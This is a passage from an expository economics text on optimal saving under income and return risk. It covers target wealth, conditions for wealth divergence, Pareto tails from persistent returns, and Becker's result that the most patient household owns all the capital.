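| γ = 2, β = 0.975 | 1.007 | Growth, return | 3.2% | Wealth grows with income; ratio stays finite | Level of wealth goes to infinity |
| γ = 2, β = 0.99 | 1.015 | Return | 2.4% | Ratio goes to infinity | Level of wealth goes to infinity |
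| γ = 0.5, β = 0.99 | 1.060 | None | No best plan | No best plan | No best plan |

The last two savers differ only in γ. As γ falls, the best plan involves very little spending well before it ceases to exist. With β at 0.99 and a million dollars of total wealth, a very rich saver spends about $24,000 a year if γ is 2 and $10,000 if γ is 1. At γ = 0.75, just above the point where return impatience fails, a best plan still exists, but the saver spends only about $330 in the first year.

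## How large targets become and how fast wealth diverges

The impatience conditions determine whether a saver's wealth has a finite target or diverges, but not how large the target is or how fast wealth diverges. A finite target may equal a thousand years' income, and diverging wealth may take a thousand years to double. In most models, these quantities can only be computed numerically. Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, derive an exact formula by reducing all income risk to one event, the permanent loss of income.

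### A formula for the target

In the model, a worker's income grows by a factor Γ each year while the job lasts. Each year the job ends with probability λ, after which the worker never earns anything again. A worker whose job has ended faces no further risk, so they spend a share k = 1 − Þ/R of their wealth every year.

Let w be a worker's wealth at the start of the year, including interest, divided by that year's income, and let s be spending divided by income. (The target for market resources is w + 1.) If w is to be the same next year for someone who keeps the job, the budget equation requires

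w = (R/Γ)(w + 1 − s).

Write d for spending in work divided by spending just after losing the job, so d = s/(kw). At the target, spending grows in line with income, and the Euler equation becomes

(Γ/Þ)^γ = 1 − λ + λd^γ.

Together these give

w = 1/(kd − 1 + Γ/R), with d = [1 + ((Γ/Þ)^γ − 1)/λ]^(1/γ).

Suppose R is 1.04, γ is 2, income while employed grows by 1 percent a year, and λ is 0.025, so jobs last 40 years on average. With β = 0.96, k is 0.0392 and d is 1.367. The target is then 1/(0.0536 − 0.0288), or about 40 years' income.

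The target is so large partly because the worker might have to live on savings forever. *A Tractable Model of Precautionary Reserves* (Carroll and Jeanne 2009) uses the same model to explain how much countries invest abroad, but gives people who have lost their income a 5 percent chance of dying each year. These people buy annuities, which pay more because they stop at death, and k rises to 1 − 0.95Þ/R. The table applies both versions to the worker above.

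| β | Þ | Fall in spending when the job ends | Target wealth, endless life | Target wealth, 20 years of life on average after the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.9992 | 27% | 40 years' income | 11 years' income |
| 0.97 | 1.0044 | 17% | 81 | 14 |
| 0.975 | 1.0070 | 10% | 153 | 17 |
| 0.98 | 1.0096 | 1.7% | 1,063 | 20 |
| 0.98087 (limit) | 1.0100 | 0 | Infinite | 21 |

The third column shows why the target becomes so large when the saver lives forever. At the target, the fear of a fall in spending exactly offsets impatience. As Þ approaches Γ, there is less impatience to offset, so the saver accepts only a smaller fall. To make the fall almost zero, they need so much wealth that losing their income hardly matters.

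Near the limit, halving the gap between Γ and Þ roughly doubles the target. Carroll and Toche's approximation makes this easier to see. With g = log(Γ/Þ),

w ≈ 1 / [g × (1 + (k/λ)(1 − (γ − 1)g/(2λ)))].

At β = 0.96 it gives 42 instead of the exact 40. As g goes to zero, w goes to infinity.

If Γ stays the same, changing λ alters the size of the target but not the limit. With λ at 0.005, so that jobs last 200 years on average, the endless-life target drops from 40 years' income to 16 at β = 0.96, and from 1,063 to 344 at β = 0.98. Both workers would still have an infinite target at β = 0.98087. The limit depends on how Þ compares with income growth for people still in work, because those who have lost their income have no ratio of wealth to income to stabilise.

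A mortal saver's target stays finite even at the limit, where it equals R/(0.05Γ). A very rich mortal worker spends a little more each year than an immortal one, because an annuity will let the same wealth fund more spending if the job ends. This slows the growth of wealth enough for a target to exist.

Carroll and Jeanne simulate a developing country whose productivity growth jumps from 2 to 6 percent a year. If the yearly risk of losing one's income also rises from 2 to 3 percent, the country ends up with net foreign assets of 70 percent of GDP, but if the risk stays at 2 percent, it ends up with net foreign debt of 136 percent of GDP. The extra percentage point of risk therefore raises net foreign assets by about two years' GDP.

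### Average wealth in simulations

Most simulated savers face temporary shocks and hold far less wealth than these targets. Carroll simulates savers with γ = 2 whose only risk is temporary shocks to income. Their average wealth is 0.43 years' income when income grows by 3 percent a year and 0.52 when it grows by 2 percent. With no growth, it is still only 2.26 years' income, although Þ is then 0.9992 and the savers are barely impatient. The ceiling calculated earlier for the same preferences is far higher, at about 600 years' income.

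Kaplan and Violante (2022), in *The Marginal Propensity to Consume in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, vary patience instead. Their households have logarithmic utility, a return of 1 percent a year and income risk estimated from American survey data. Increasing β from 0.980 to 0.988 raises average wealth from 4.1 to 9.4 times annual earnings. Kaplan and Violante chose each β to match a measure of actual wealth, so the close fit to American averages does not test the model. Their households live for only 50 adult years on average, which limits how much wealth the most patient can build up.

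An online programming lecture, *The Income Fluctuation Problem I*, gives a smaller example with β = 0.98 and γ = 1.5. Income is either 1 or 1.22, and a bad spell lasts 2.5 periods on average. Average wealth nearly doubles, from 0.28 to 0.55, as the return rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, but even 0.55 is less than half a period's average income. The table compares the three sets of simulations by how close Þ is to income growth, G. Ignoring the effect of death in Kaplan and Violante's model, wealth diverges when the ratio in the second column reaches 1.

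| Simulation | Þ/G | Average wealth, in periods of average income |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll, 3% income growth | 0.970 | 0.43 |
| Carroll, 2% income growth | 0.980 | 0.52 |
| Carroll, no income growth | 0.999 | 2.26 |
| Kaplan and Violante, β = 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.6 |
| Kaplan and Violante, β = 0.980 | 0.990 | 4.1 |
| Kaplan and Violante, β = 0.988 | 0.998 | 9.4 |
| *The Income Fluctuation Problem I*, 1% return | 0.993 | 0.23 |
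| *The Income Fluctuation Problem I*, 1.5% return | 0.996 | 0.46 |

Wealth rises as the ratio approaches 1 within each model, but the ratio is a poor guide to differences in wealth between models. Kaplan and Violante's savers at 0.990 have about 18 times as much as the lecture's savers at 0.993, mainly because they face larger and more persistent income risk. Wealth also depends on the curvature of utility. When Kaplan and Violante raise γ from 1 to 6, they have to lower β to 0.840 to keep average wealth at 4.1 times earnings. Þ is then 0.973, almost three times as far from the limit as with logarithmic utility.

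None of these simulations shows wealth growing without bound. Wieland's *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)* reproduces S. Rao Aiyagari's graph of average wealth against the interest rate, in which wealth tends to infinity as βR approaches 1 from below. Aiyagari adds that wealth need not rise with every increase in the interest rate. Carroll's figure of 2.26 suggests that, with modest temporary shocks, the curve becomes steep only when βR is extremely close to 1.

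### Growth past the limit

When Þ is above G, a very rich saver's ratio of wealth to income grows by a factor of about Þ/G a year. With R = 1.04, G = 1.01, γ = 2 and β = 0.99, the saver's wealth grows by 1.47 percent a year and income by 1 percent, so the ratio rises by 0.46 percent a year and doubles in about 150 years. If the return is 10 percent instead, wealth grows by 4.36 percent a year and the ratio doubles in 21 years. Over a century, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.6 at the lower return and 26 at the higher one.

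Greater patience cannot speed up divergence nearly as much as a higher return can. Even a saver who cared equally about every year, with β = 1, would need 72 years to double the ratio at a return of 4 percent. Since β cannot reasonably exceed 1, fast divergence with γ = 2 requires a high return. A higher γ slows divergence further or prevents it. At γ = 5 and β = 0.99, the saver earning 4 percent now has a finite target, and the one earning 10 percent needs 98 years to double the ratio.

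If income is certain, it is easy to work out the path of someone who starts with no savings. Their total wealth includes the present value of their current and future income, which is 34.7 times current income when the return is 4 percent and income grows 1 percent a year. Total wealth then grows by a factor of Þ each year from the start. The table shows the savings of people who start with none, relative to their current income.

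| Saver with certain income, γ = 2, G = 1.01 | Time for a very rich saver's ratio to double | Savings after 40 years | Savings after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.982, 4% return | 1,200 years | 0.8 years' income | 2.1 years' income |
| β = 0.99, 4% return | 150 years | 7 | 20 |
| β = 0.99, 10% return | 21 years | 33 | 309 |

Income risk would add some precautionary saving to these figures, mostly in the early years.

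### The speed when βR is exactly 1

If βR is 1 and income does not grow, wealth goes to infinity only because of risk. Chamberlain and Wilson's theorem does not give a rate of growth, and their proof by contradiction does not show how long the marginal value of wealth takes to approach zero. No single rate could cover all their cases, because the theorem holds for both large and small risks, and wealth grows more slowly when the risk is smaller.

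An approximation gives an idea of the speed for a rich saver with passing shocks. If income has a standard deviation of σ, spending has a standard deviation of kσ from one year to the next. Expanding the Euler equation to second order then gives expected spending growth of

(γ + 1)/2 × (kσ/c)².

In the earlier coin-toss example, income is either 50 or 150 each year, with R = 1.04 and γ = 2. A saver with savings worth about 25 years' average income spends 200 a year. A good or bad year moves that spending up or down by 1.92. The precautionary motive raises it by only 0.028 a year on average, and by less as the saver gets richer. After a century, average spending has risen by about 3, but luck has produced a standard deviation of about 19 across savers. Roughly 44 percent of them are poorer than when they started.

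The formula also implies that average squared spending rises by a constant amount each year, (γ + 2)k²σ², which here is 14.8. Typical spending therefore grows with the square root of time. It takes about 8,000 years to go from 200 to 400, and four times as long to double again. If the coin toss were between 75 and 125 instead, each doubling would take four times as long.

Simulations seldom include this case, because economists usually compute the long-run distribution of wealth and here there isn't one. The lecture's program stops with an error unless βR is below 1. Carroll and Jeanne set βR to exactly 1, but their workers' income grows by 5 percent a year, so the workers still have a finite target of 4.85 years' income.

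### Savers on either side of the limit

Crossing the limit changes a saver's behavior very little from year to year. With R = 1.04, γ = 2 and income growth of 1 percent, a very rich saver with β = 0.98 spends 2.93 percent of their wealth a year, and one with β = 0.982 spends 2.83 percent. Only the more patient saver's ratio of wealth to income grows without bound. If both start with the same wealth, the more patient saver is about 4 percent richer after 40 years.

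Differences in income risk can easily outweigh this. Carroll and Jeanne's workers are well inside the limit, with Þ about 5 percent below the growth of their income. But they might lose that income permanently, so they save more than a third of it on average in their first ten years. Those still working after 40 years hold 99 percent of the target, or about 4.8 years' income. The saver with β = 0.982 and a riskless income earns the same 4 percent return and has no target. After 40 years they have saved 0.8 years' income, and they need about 227 years to save 4.85 years' income. With β = 0.99, well past the limit, they would reach that amount in 28 years.

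## Random returns: stable distributions with no upper limit

Income risk becomes negligible once savers are very rich, but return risk does not. A 20 percent loss takes $200,000 from someone with $1 million and $200 million from someone with $1 billion. A random return therefore changes what very rich savers do, and comparing βR with 1 is no longer enough to tell whether their wealth stays bounded.

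### Spending that diverges or passes every level

Suppose a saver holds everything in a fund whose yearly return factor R is lognormal and independent from year to year, with an average of 1.041 and a log standard deviation σ of 0.2. The average return is about 4 percent, but because gains and losses compound, money left in the fund typically grows at the average of log R, which is only 0.02, or about 2 percent a year.

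Chamberlain and Wilson prove that if the probabilities governing returns stay the same over time and E[log βR] is above 0, spending goes to infinity with probability 1, provided the saver has some income to start with. The supermartingale argument for a constant return still works, with the product βR₁ × βR₂ × … × βR_t in place of (βR)^t. The logarithm of this product is a sum that grows in the long run by an average of E[log βR] a year, so the product goes to infinity and the marginal value of wealth goes to zero. For the fund, E[log βR] is above 0 only if β is above 0.980. With a constant return of 4.1 percent, a β above 0.961 would be enough.

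If E[log βR] is exactly 0, the logarithm of the product of βR over time has no trend, but it fluctuates enough to exceed every level at some time. When the product is very large, the marginal value of wealth is very small and spending is very high. Chamberlain and Wilson conclude that spending exceeds every level at some time, even if income is certain. By contrast, if the return were constant and βR equal to 1, certain income would normally keep spending bounded.

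This result is weaker than divergence because spending can fall back after it rises. A very rich saver with logarithmic utility saves a share β of their wealth, which is then multiplied by R. If E[log βR] is 0, log wealth is a random walk without drift, so it eventually exceeds any given level but later falls back below it. Logarithmic utility violates Chamberlain and Wilson's assumption that utility is bounded, but this example shows why they could not prove a stronger result in general.

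Returns also have to vary in a way that accumulates. Suppose an asset pays a fixed money return of 1/β while consumer prices fluctuate between fixed limits. The real return is random every year, but a price rise that lowers it now has to be reversed later. The product of the βR terms is the starting price divided by the current one, so it never becomes very large. In this case, Chamberlain and Wilson prove divergence provided that income and returns together are uncertain enough.

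### How much very rich savers keep

Chamberlain and Wilson's condition does not depend on the curvature γ, although curvature affects how savers respond to risky returns. Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2015), in *The wealth distribution in Bewley economies with capital income risk*, study savers with γ of at least 1 and returns that are independent from year to year. They prove that, as wealth rises, the share spent approaches

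1 − (βE[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ),

which is what someone with no other income would spend. If R is constant, this is the riskless share, 1 − Þ/R.

Multiplying the share kept by R gives the factor by which a very rich saver's wealth changes. For a lognormal return, the average yearly change in log wealth is

d = (1/γ) × [log(βE[R]) + γ(γ − 2)σ²/2].

Wealth has a stable distribution if d is negative and goes to infinity if d is positive. When γ is 2, the sign of d depends only on whether βE[R] is above or below 1, as with a constant return. When γ is below 2, volatile returns hold wealth down because losses compound. When γ is above 2, the saver's precaution outweighs that effect. The table shows the results for four savers with β = 0.95 who hold the fund and have bounded income.

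| γ | Share of wealth spent when very rich | Typical yearly change in wealth when very rich | Wealth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | −3.1% | Stable distribution |
| 2 | 2.5% | −0.6% | Stable distribution |
| 3 | 0.4% | +1.6% | Goes to infinity |
| 4 | Approaches 0 | +2.0% | Goes to infinity |

All four savers have a βE[R] of 0.989. If the return were a constant 4.1 percent, they would be absolutely impatient and each would have a ceiling on wealth. With the fund, none of them has a ceiling, and wealth diverges for any γ above about 2.25. E[log βR] is −0.031 for all four, so Chamberlain and Wilson's condition is sufficient for divergence but not necessary.

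### Returns and patience that come in spells

Returns may also be persistent, and patience may change over time. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2020), in *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth*, allow for both by replacing β and βR with long-run averages. For any factor φ that varies from year to year, they define

G_φ = the limit of (E[φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φₙ])^(1/n) as n goes to infinity.

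This is the yearly growth factor of the average product. If φ is independent from year to year, it equals the ordinary average, and if φ is persistent, it is usually higher, because long runs of high values compound. Their conditions are:

- G_β below 1, which replaces β < 1;
- G_βR below 1, which replaces βR < 1;
- K × G_R below 1, where K is an upper limit on the share of wealth the saver keeps.

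The first two conditions, with mild restrictions on income, ensure a unique best plan. The third ensures that wealth has a stable distribution. The second is stricter than necessary in some cases. For example, a saver with γ = 2, β = 0.99 and a constant return of 4 percent has a best plan even though βR is above 1.

The first condition allows a saver to sometimes care more about next year than this one. Suppose β is 1.01 in patient spells that last 5 years on average and 0.95 in impatient spells that last 10. G_β is 0.972, so the condition holds. If the spells last 100 and 200 years instead, β has the same average but G_β is just above 1, so the condition fails. Ma and colleagues prove that lifetime utility is infinite in this case if utility from income is always positive.

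Now fix β at 0.96 and γ at 2, and let the return switch between 6 percent in good spells and zero in bad ones. βR is 1.018 in good years and 0.96 in bad years. If the good return lasted forever and income did not grow, this saver's wealth would go to infinity. Suppose that a good year follows a good year with probability p = 0.8 and a bad year follows a bad year with probability q = 0.9, so that the spells average 5 and 10 years. With two states, G_φ is the larger solution λ of

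λ² − (p × φ_good + q × φ_bad)λ + (p + q − 1) × φ_good × φ_bad = 0.

This gives 0.981 for βR, so a best plan exists, and 1.022 for R alone. With constant relative risk aversion, K^γ can be set to the highest value of E[βR^(1−γ)] across the saver's possible current states, which makes K 0.977. Multiplying 0.977 by 1.022 gives 0.998, so a stable distribution exists too.

A very rich saver in this example spends about 3 percent of their wealth a year, so it grows by 2.8 percent a year in good spells and shrinks by 2.8 percent in bad ones. Since bad spells take up two-thirds of the time, wealth typically falls by about 1 percent a year over the long run.

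In the next table, the spells get longer while the average return stays at 2 percent. The last column gives the Pareto exponent of wealth, which is lower when extreme fortunes are more common.

| Average length of good and bad spells | G_βR | K × G_R | Pareto exponent of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 years | 0.981 | 0.998 | 4.3 |
| 10 and 20 years | 0.984 | 1.003 | 2.0 |
| 20 and 40 years | 0.990 | 1.009 | 1.0 |

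In the last two rows, the third condition fails, but wealth still has a stable distribution because a very rich saver's wealth typically falls. The condition is too strict here because K is calculated as if savers always kept the largest share they would keep in any state. In the last row, the exponent is close to 1, the value at which average wealth becomes infinite.

### How lucky runs produce a Pareto tail

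A wealth distribution has a Pareto tail with exponent a if, for large x, the share of people with wealth above x is roughly proportional to x^(−a). Doubling x then divides that share by about 2^a.

Lucky runs of returns produce this pattern. With spells of 5 and 10 years, a rich saver in a good spell needs about 25 more good years in a row to double their wealth, and the chance of that is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4 percent. Each further doubling is equally unlikely, so the number of savers who get that far falls by a factor of about 256 each time, which corresponds to an exponent of 8.

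Ma and colleagues' theorem counts only unbroken runs of growth, so it guarantees a tail at least as heavy as this. Savers can also become rich over several good spells with short bad ones between them. Including those paths, using a formula used in *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich*, lowers the exponent to 4.3. With that exponent, doubling the wealth threshold cuts the share of savers above it by a factor of about 20.

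Persistence is not essential. Benhabib and colleagues obtain a Pareto tail with returns that are independent from year to year and income that lies between fixed limits. Besides γ of at least 1, their main conditions are

- βE[R^(1−γ)] < 1;
- (βE[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ) × E[R] < 1;
- a positive probability that βR is above 1.

The first two assumptions keep wealth from growing without bound on average, and the third makes large fortunes possible. If the best incomes and returns are also good enough for someone with no savings to start saving, wealth has a single stable distribution with no upper limit.

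For a lognormal return, the Pareto exponent is −2d/σ², where d is the average yearly change in log wealth. The saver with γ = 1 who holds the fund has an exponent of about 1.6 and meets the three conditions above. The saver with γ = 2 has an exponent of about 0.3. The distribution of their wealth is also stable, but its mean is infinite and the second condition fails.

Individual savers keep moving within a stable wealth distribution. To ensure this, Ma and colleagues assume that income can be low in some persistent state, so a long enough run of low income eventually reduces any fortune. The share of time one household spends above a given wealth level then equals the share of households above that level at any moment. With an exponent of 2, a household spends about a quarter as much time above $20 million as above $10 million.

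### Why a constant return cannot explain the data

Lucky runs of this kind cannot happen when patience and the return are constant, which is why wealth cannot have a heavier tail than income under Stachurski and Toda's impossibility theorem. In the two-state example, by contrast, wealth has a Pareto tail even if every saver earns the same salary every year.

The evidence supports models that relax these assumptions. de Vries and Toda (2021), in *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space*, use household surveys from 52 countries between 1967 and 2018. The median Pareto exponent is 1.46 for capital income and 3.35 for labor income. They reject equality of the two exponents in 86 percent of the samples, and the capital exponent is smaller every time. If everyone earned the same constant return, capital income would be proportional to wealth, so the theorem would rule out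 this pattern. Some of the surveys cap the highest reported incomes, which is a weakness, but the gap is very large.

Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2018), in *The Income Fluctuation Problem with Capital Income Risk*, cite Norwegian tax records in which average returns vary between people with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for financial assets and 8 for net worth. These differences are highly persistent. In their simulations, both persistent returns and changing volatility make the tail of the wealth distribution heavier.

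The heavy tail has possible explanations other than random returns. Benhabib and colleagues mention that models with random lifespans and bequests can also produce a heavy tail. Changes in patience can too, and the surveys do not show which explanation is right.

### When the very rich spend almost nothing

In the first table, the saver with γ = 4 spends a share of wealth that approaches zero as they get richer. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* gives the general condition. If returns are independent from year to year, the share approaches zero when

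βE[R^(1−γ)] ≥ 1,

while β and βE[R] are still below 1. This is the failure of return impatience in a world with random returns, though a saver whose income is always positive still has a best plan.

The condition can hold only if γ is above 1 and savers can lose money. When γ is 4, R^(1−γ) is 1/R³, so a year in which wealth halves counts eight times as much as a year in which it stays the same. Rich savers who fear such losses save almost everything to protect themselves. With a constant return, the condition would require R to be below 1, so savings would lose value every year.

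For a lognormal return, the condition becomes

−log β ≤ (γ − 1) × (γσ²/2 − log E[R]).

With the fund and β = 0.95, it holds when γ is at least 3.2. If σ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, γ would have to be at least 9.2, so the result depends heavily on how much of their wealth savers put at risk.

The paper also tests the idea in a model of the American economy. People are employed workers, unemployed workers or entrepreneurs, and only entrepreneurs hold risky assets, which make up 64 percent of their wealth. The yearly discount rate is 4 percent. The share spent by the very rich approaches zero once γ is above about 3. The Pareto exponent of wealth is 1.71 with γ = 4 and 3.75 with γ = 2. The exponent for actual American wealth is 1.52, a figure the paper takes from a 2018 study by Philip Vermeulen, so the γ = 4 model, with near-zero spending at the top, fits much better.

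With γ = 4, the share spent is still falling toward its limit when wealth is 10 billion times a worker's monthly pay. Real fortunes are far smaller, so how the share declines at ordinary levels of wealth matters more than the limit.

The stable distribution in this model also depends on taxes. The paper checks stability with a growth factor for average returns, adjusted for economic growth, which must be below 1. The factor is only slightly below that limit, at 0.9991 a month, and this includes a 40 percent estate tax that each family pays about once every 25 years. Without the tax, the factor would be about 1.0004 and the check would fail, although that alone would not prove that wealth diverges.

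### Savers who value wealth itself

People may also save because they like being wealthy, for the status or power it brings. In Ma and Toda (2025), in *Optimal Savings with Preference for Wealth*, each year's utility has one term for spending and one for wealth w:

c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) + b × w^(1−ω)/(1 − ω).

Here b is the weight on wealth, and ω is the curvature of the wealth term. The outcome for very rich savers depends mainly on which curvature is larger.

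- If ω is below γ, the share of wealth spent approaches zero.
- If ω equals γ, the share approaches a positive number, which is lower than it would be without the taste for wealth.
- If ω is above γ, the taste for wealth makes no difference in the limit, provided the share would be positive without it.

Suppose γ is 2 and ω is 1. When spending and wealth both double, the value of an extra unit of spending falls to a quarter, but the value of an extra unit of wealth falls only to a half. Richer savers therefore save a larger share of each extra unit. At very high levels of wealth, their spending grows no faster than the square root of wealth, so someone with 100 times the wealth would spend at most about 10 times as much.

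Unlike the explanation based on fear of losses, this one works with a constant positive return. Ma and Toda were partly responding to criticism of the earlier theory. They report that Gaillard and colleagues argued in 2023 that the earlier theory's condition for a zero share fails at empirically plausible values. The new theory avoids that problem, but it depends on how people value wealth relative to spending at levels that very few reach.

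A taste for wealth can also make an absolutely impatient saver grow richer forever. With R = 1.04, savers who spend less than 3.85 percent of their wealth each year get richer every year, whatever they earn. When γ is 2 and β is 0.96, a very rich saver with no taste for wealth spends 3.92 percent, which is just enough to keep wealth bounded if income is bounded too. With a taste for wealth and ω below 2, the share spent falls below 3.85 percent at some level of wealth, and anyone who gets past that level keeps getting richer. If ω is 2, the same happens when b is above about 1.08.

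## Whether one very patient saver can keep earning a high return

A saver whose wealth always grew faster than the economy would eventually own most of it. The divergence results take the return as given, which is reasonable while the saver is small. But capital usually earns less as it accumulates, because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. A very patient saver therefore lowers the return that their wealth needs to keep growing.

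### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different constant rates. Families whose discount rate is below the return increase their spending over time, and the others reduce theirs. The economy can therefore be in a steady state only when the first group has reached "bliss", the most utility that spending can give, and the second is down to bare subsistence.

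Most later models have no bliss point, so only a lower return can stop a patient family from accumulating. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, credit the proof for this kind of economy to Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). Becker added a ban on borrowing and showed that the economy has one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital.

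In a steady state, each household spends the same amount every year, so its marginal utility is constant. The Euler equation then requires βR to equal 1 for any household that owns capital. A household without capital may have βR below 1, because it would like to borrow and cannot, but no household can have βR above 1. Somebody must own the capital, and it has to be the most patient household, because if βR were 1 for a less patient one, it would be above 1 for the most patient. The long-run return factor R is therefore 1/β, where β is the most patient household's discount factor, and everyone else lives on their wages.

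For an example, take one household with β = 0.99 and one with β = 0.95, each supplying one worker. Pichler and Sorger (2006), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model*, use a production function in which output is K^0.36 × L^0.64, where K is capital and L is the number of workers, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The return factor is then

R = 0.95 + 0.36 × (L/K)^0.64.

If both households had β = 0.95, capital would settle at 14.2 and the return at 5.3 percent. At that return, βR is 1.042 for the household with β = 0.99. With γ = 2, it would want its spending to grow by 2.1 percent a year forever. It therefore saves, so capital builds up and the return falls until R reaches 1/0.99, a return of 1.0 percent. Capital is then 32.8, and the patient household owns all of it.

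The patient household owns all the wealth but spends only 19 percent more than the household that owns nothing. Each household earns a wage of 1.75, and the patient one receives only 0.33 in interest on wealth worth almost 19 years' wages.

Becker's theorem describes the steady state, but the economy may not reach it. Mitra and Sorger report that when time runs in separate periods, less patient households must run out of capital again and again, but they can rebuild some in between. In one published example, even the most patient household keeps running out. Mitra and Sorger prove that neither pattern occurs in continuous time. The most patient household then owns all the capital after some finite date, and the economy converges to Becker's steady state.

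### Income risk and the limit on the return

With risky income, a stationary equilibrium, in which the return and the distribution of wealth stay the same, requires βR below 1 for every type of saver, and the most patient type sets the tightest limit on the return. Stachurski and Toda derive this from Chamberlain and Wilson's theorem. If βR were 1 or more for some type, the spending of everyone of that type would go to infinity, and total spending would exceed anything the economy could produce.

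Violante describes the same result in terms of supply and demand. As R rises towards 1/β, the total wealth that savers want to hold goes to infinity, while the capital that firms want stays finite. The two amounts must therefore be equal at some return below 1/β.

In this setting, βR below 1 is a result of equilibrium, not an assumption about people's patience. Suppose everyone has β = 0.96 and the return is 3.5 percent, so βR is 0.994. If everyone's β rises to 0.99, βR jumps to 1.025 and wealth starts to grow without limit. The extra capital lowers the return, and a new stationary state is possible only once the return falls below 1.01 percent, which brings βR back under 1. The same would happen at β = 0.999, with a return below 0.1 percent. An economist who finds βR below 1 therefore learns little about whether savers are patient. The argument does not apply to an economy that has not yet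 reached a stationary state.

It also does not limit the share of wealth that the patient savers own. At some return just below their limit, they are willing to hold whatever capital the others do not. At a return of 1 percent, savers with β = 0.95 and γ = 2 have a Þ of 0.98. Carroll's simulated savers with the same ratio of Þ to income growth held about half a year's income. If the impatient half of the population in the example held that much, the patient half would own about 97 percent of the capital. If only one household in a hundred were patient, that household would still own about 94 percent, or nearly 900 years' wages.

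Much smaller differences in patience can also produce great inequality. Carroll et al. (2013) find that quarterly discount factors between roughly 0.98 and 0.99 are enough to match the American wealth distribution, in which the richest 1 percent owned 35 percent of net wealth in 2010 and the bottom 60 percent owned 2.4 percent.

The limit depends on savers living forever. Stachurski and Toda also consider an economy where people have a constant chance of dying each year and hold annuities. If discount factors differ across types, at least one type has βR above 1 in equilibrium. With γ = 2 and βR = 1.02, such a saver's wealth grows about 1 percent a year until they die. Total wealth stays finite because each saver's accumulation ends at death.

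### A saver who knows they move the return

In Becker's model, households take the return as given, even though one of them ends up owning all the capital. Pichler and Sorger, following earlier work by Sorger, call this inconsistent because a rational household that owned all the capital would notice that it influences the return.

In the example, when the patient household owns all 32.8 units of capital, saving one more unit earns it 0.010 a year and raises its wage by 0.019. But the extra unit also lowers the return on the capital it already owns, reducing its income from that capital by 0.038. Its total income therefore falls by 0.009 a year, and a household that understood this would have stopped saving much earlier.

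Pichler and Sorger compare several ways of modelling such households. In the simplest model, each household knows how total capital affects the return and wages, and takes the other households' saving plans as given. The table applies that model's steady-state condition to the example and to an economy with the patient household and 99 impatient ones.

| Households | Do they allow for their influence? | Return | Patient household's βR | Patient household's share of capital |
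|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patient, 1 impatient | No | 1.0% | 1.000 | 100% |
| 1 patient, 1 impatient | Yes | 3.1% | 1.021 | 91% |
| 1 patient, 99 impatient | No | 1.0% | 1.000 | 100% |
| 1 patient, 99 impatient | Yes | 5.2% | 1.042 | 65% |

So one very patient saver can keep earning a high return by choosing to hold less wealth. Their βR stays above 1 forever, but their wealth is finite because they gain much less than R from one more unit of saving. The advantage is largest in the last row, where the patient household supplies 1 percent of the labor and almost all of the wage gains from its saving go to other people.

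If a second, equally patient household (β = 0.99) joins the two-household economy, the return falls from 3.1 to about 1.7 percent, because each patient household bears only part of the cost of lowering it. Pichler and Sorger prove that when all households are identical, allowing for their influence on the return does not change the steady state.

They also solve a version in which households respond to each other's current wealth. With discount factors of 0.94 and 0.91, the patient household holds 7.2 of the 9.7 units of capital. If both households ignored their influence, the patient one would hold all 12.1 units.

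### Complete markets and accurate beliefs

In Becker's economy, impatient households always keep their wages. They can lose their wages too if markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible future event and on their own future pay. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study which savers survive in such a market. A saver vanishes if their spending goes to zero in the long run.

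Among savers with equally accurate beliefs, only the most patient survive. Suppose two savers have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95. Both face the same prices for future spending, so the less patient saver's marginal utility rises relative to the other's by a factor of 0.99/0.95 each year. If γ = 2 for both, the less patient saver's spending falls relative to the other's by 2 percent a year and halves about every 34 years. With logarithmic utility, it halves about every 17 years. When total income is bounded, the curvature of utility affects how fast the less patient saver's spending shrinks toward zero, but not which saver survives.

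Blume and Easley let beliefs differ too. Each year one of several events occurs, independently of earlier years. If P(e) is the true probability of event e and Q(e) is the probability a saver gives it, that saver's survival index is

log β − Σ P(e) × log[P(e)/Q(e)].

The sum, called relative entropy, is zero for accurate beliefs and positive for all others. Any saver whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes with probability 1. A saver with wrong beliefs bets too much on some events and too little on others, and the losses compound just as the effects of impatience do.

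Suppose the event is a fair coin toss. A saver with β = 0.99 who thinks heads has a 60 percent chance still outlasts an accurate saver with β = 0.95, but would vanish if they thought the chance was 65 percent. The break-even belief is about 64 percent. Against an accurate saver with β = 0.98, an error of just over 7 percentage points cancels the advantage in patience. When the patient saver wins with wrong beliefs, asset prices come to reflect those beliefs.

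The result depends on two assumptions that the saving problem in earlier sections often breaks. One is that total income stays bounded. If the economy grows by a factor of G a year, a saver without risk increases spending at the same rate when the return factor is G^γ/β, and the saver with the lowest such figure eventually holds most of the wealth. With growth of 1 percent, the figure is 1.030 for a saver with β = 0.99 and γ = 2, but 1.025 for one with β = 0.98 and γ = 0.5. The second saver has the lower figure despite having the lower discount factor, because they are more willing to let their spending rise.

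The other assumption is that markets are complete. Blume and Easley note that when people cannot insure their income, an overly optimistic saver may save too much and end up dominating the market, even over savers with accurate beliefs.

### When the return stays high

The equilibrium argument depends on the return falling as capital accumulates. If output instead rises in proportion to capital, as it might if machines could replace workers at a constant cost, technology fixes the return and saving doesn't lower it. Hayashi points out that at a constant interest rate, households generally divide into those whose wealth shrinks to zero or subsistence and those whose wealth grows without bound. At a constant 4 percent with γ = 2, the wealth of someone who lives off savings shrinks if β = 0.95 and grows without bound if β = 0.99.

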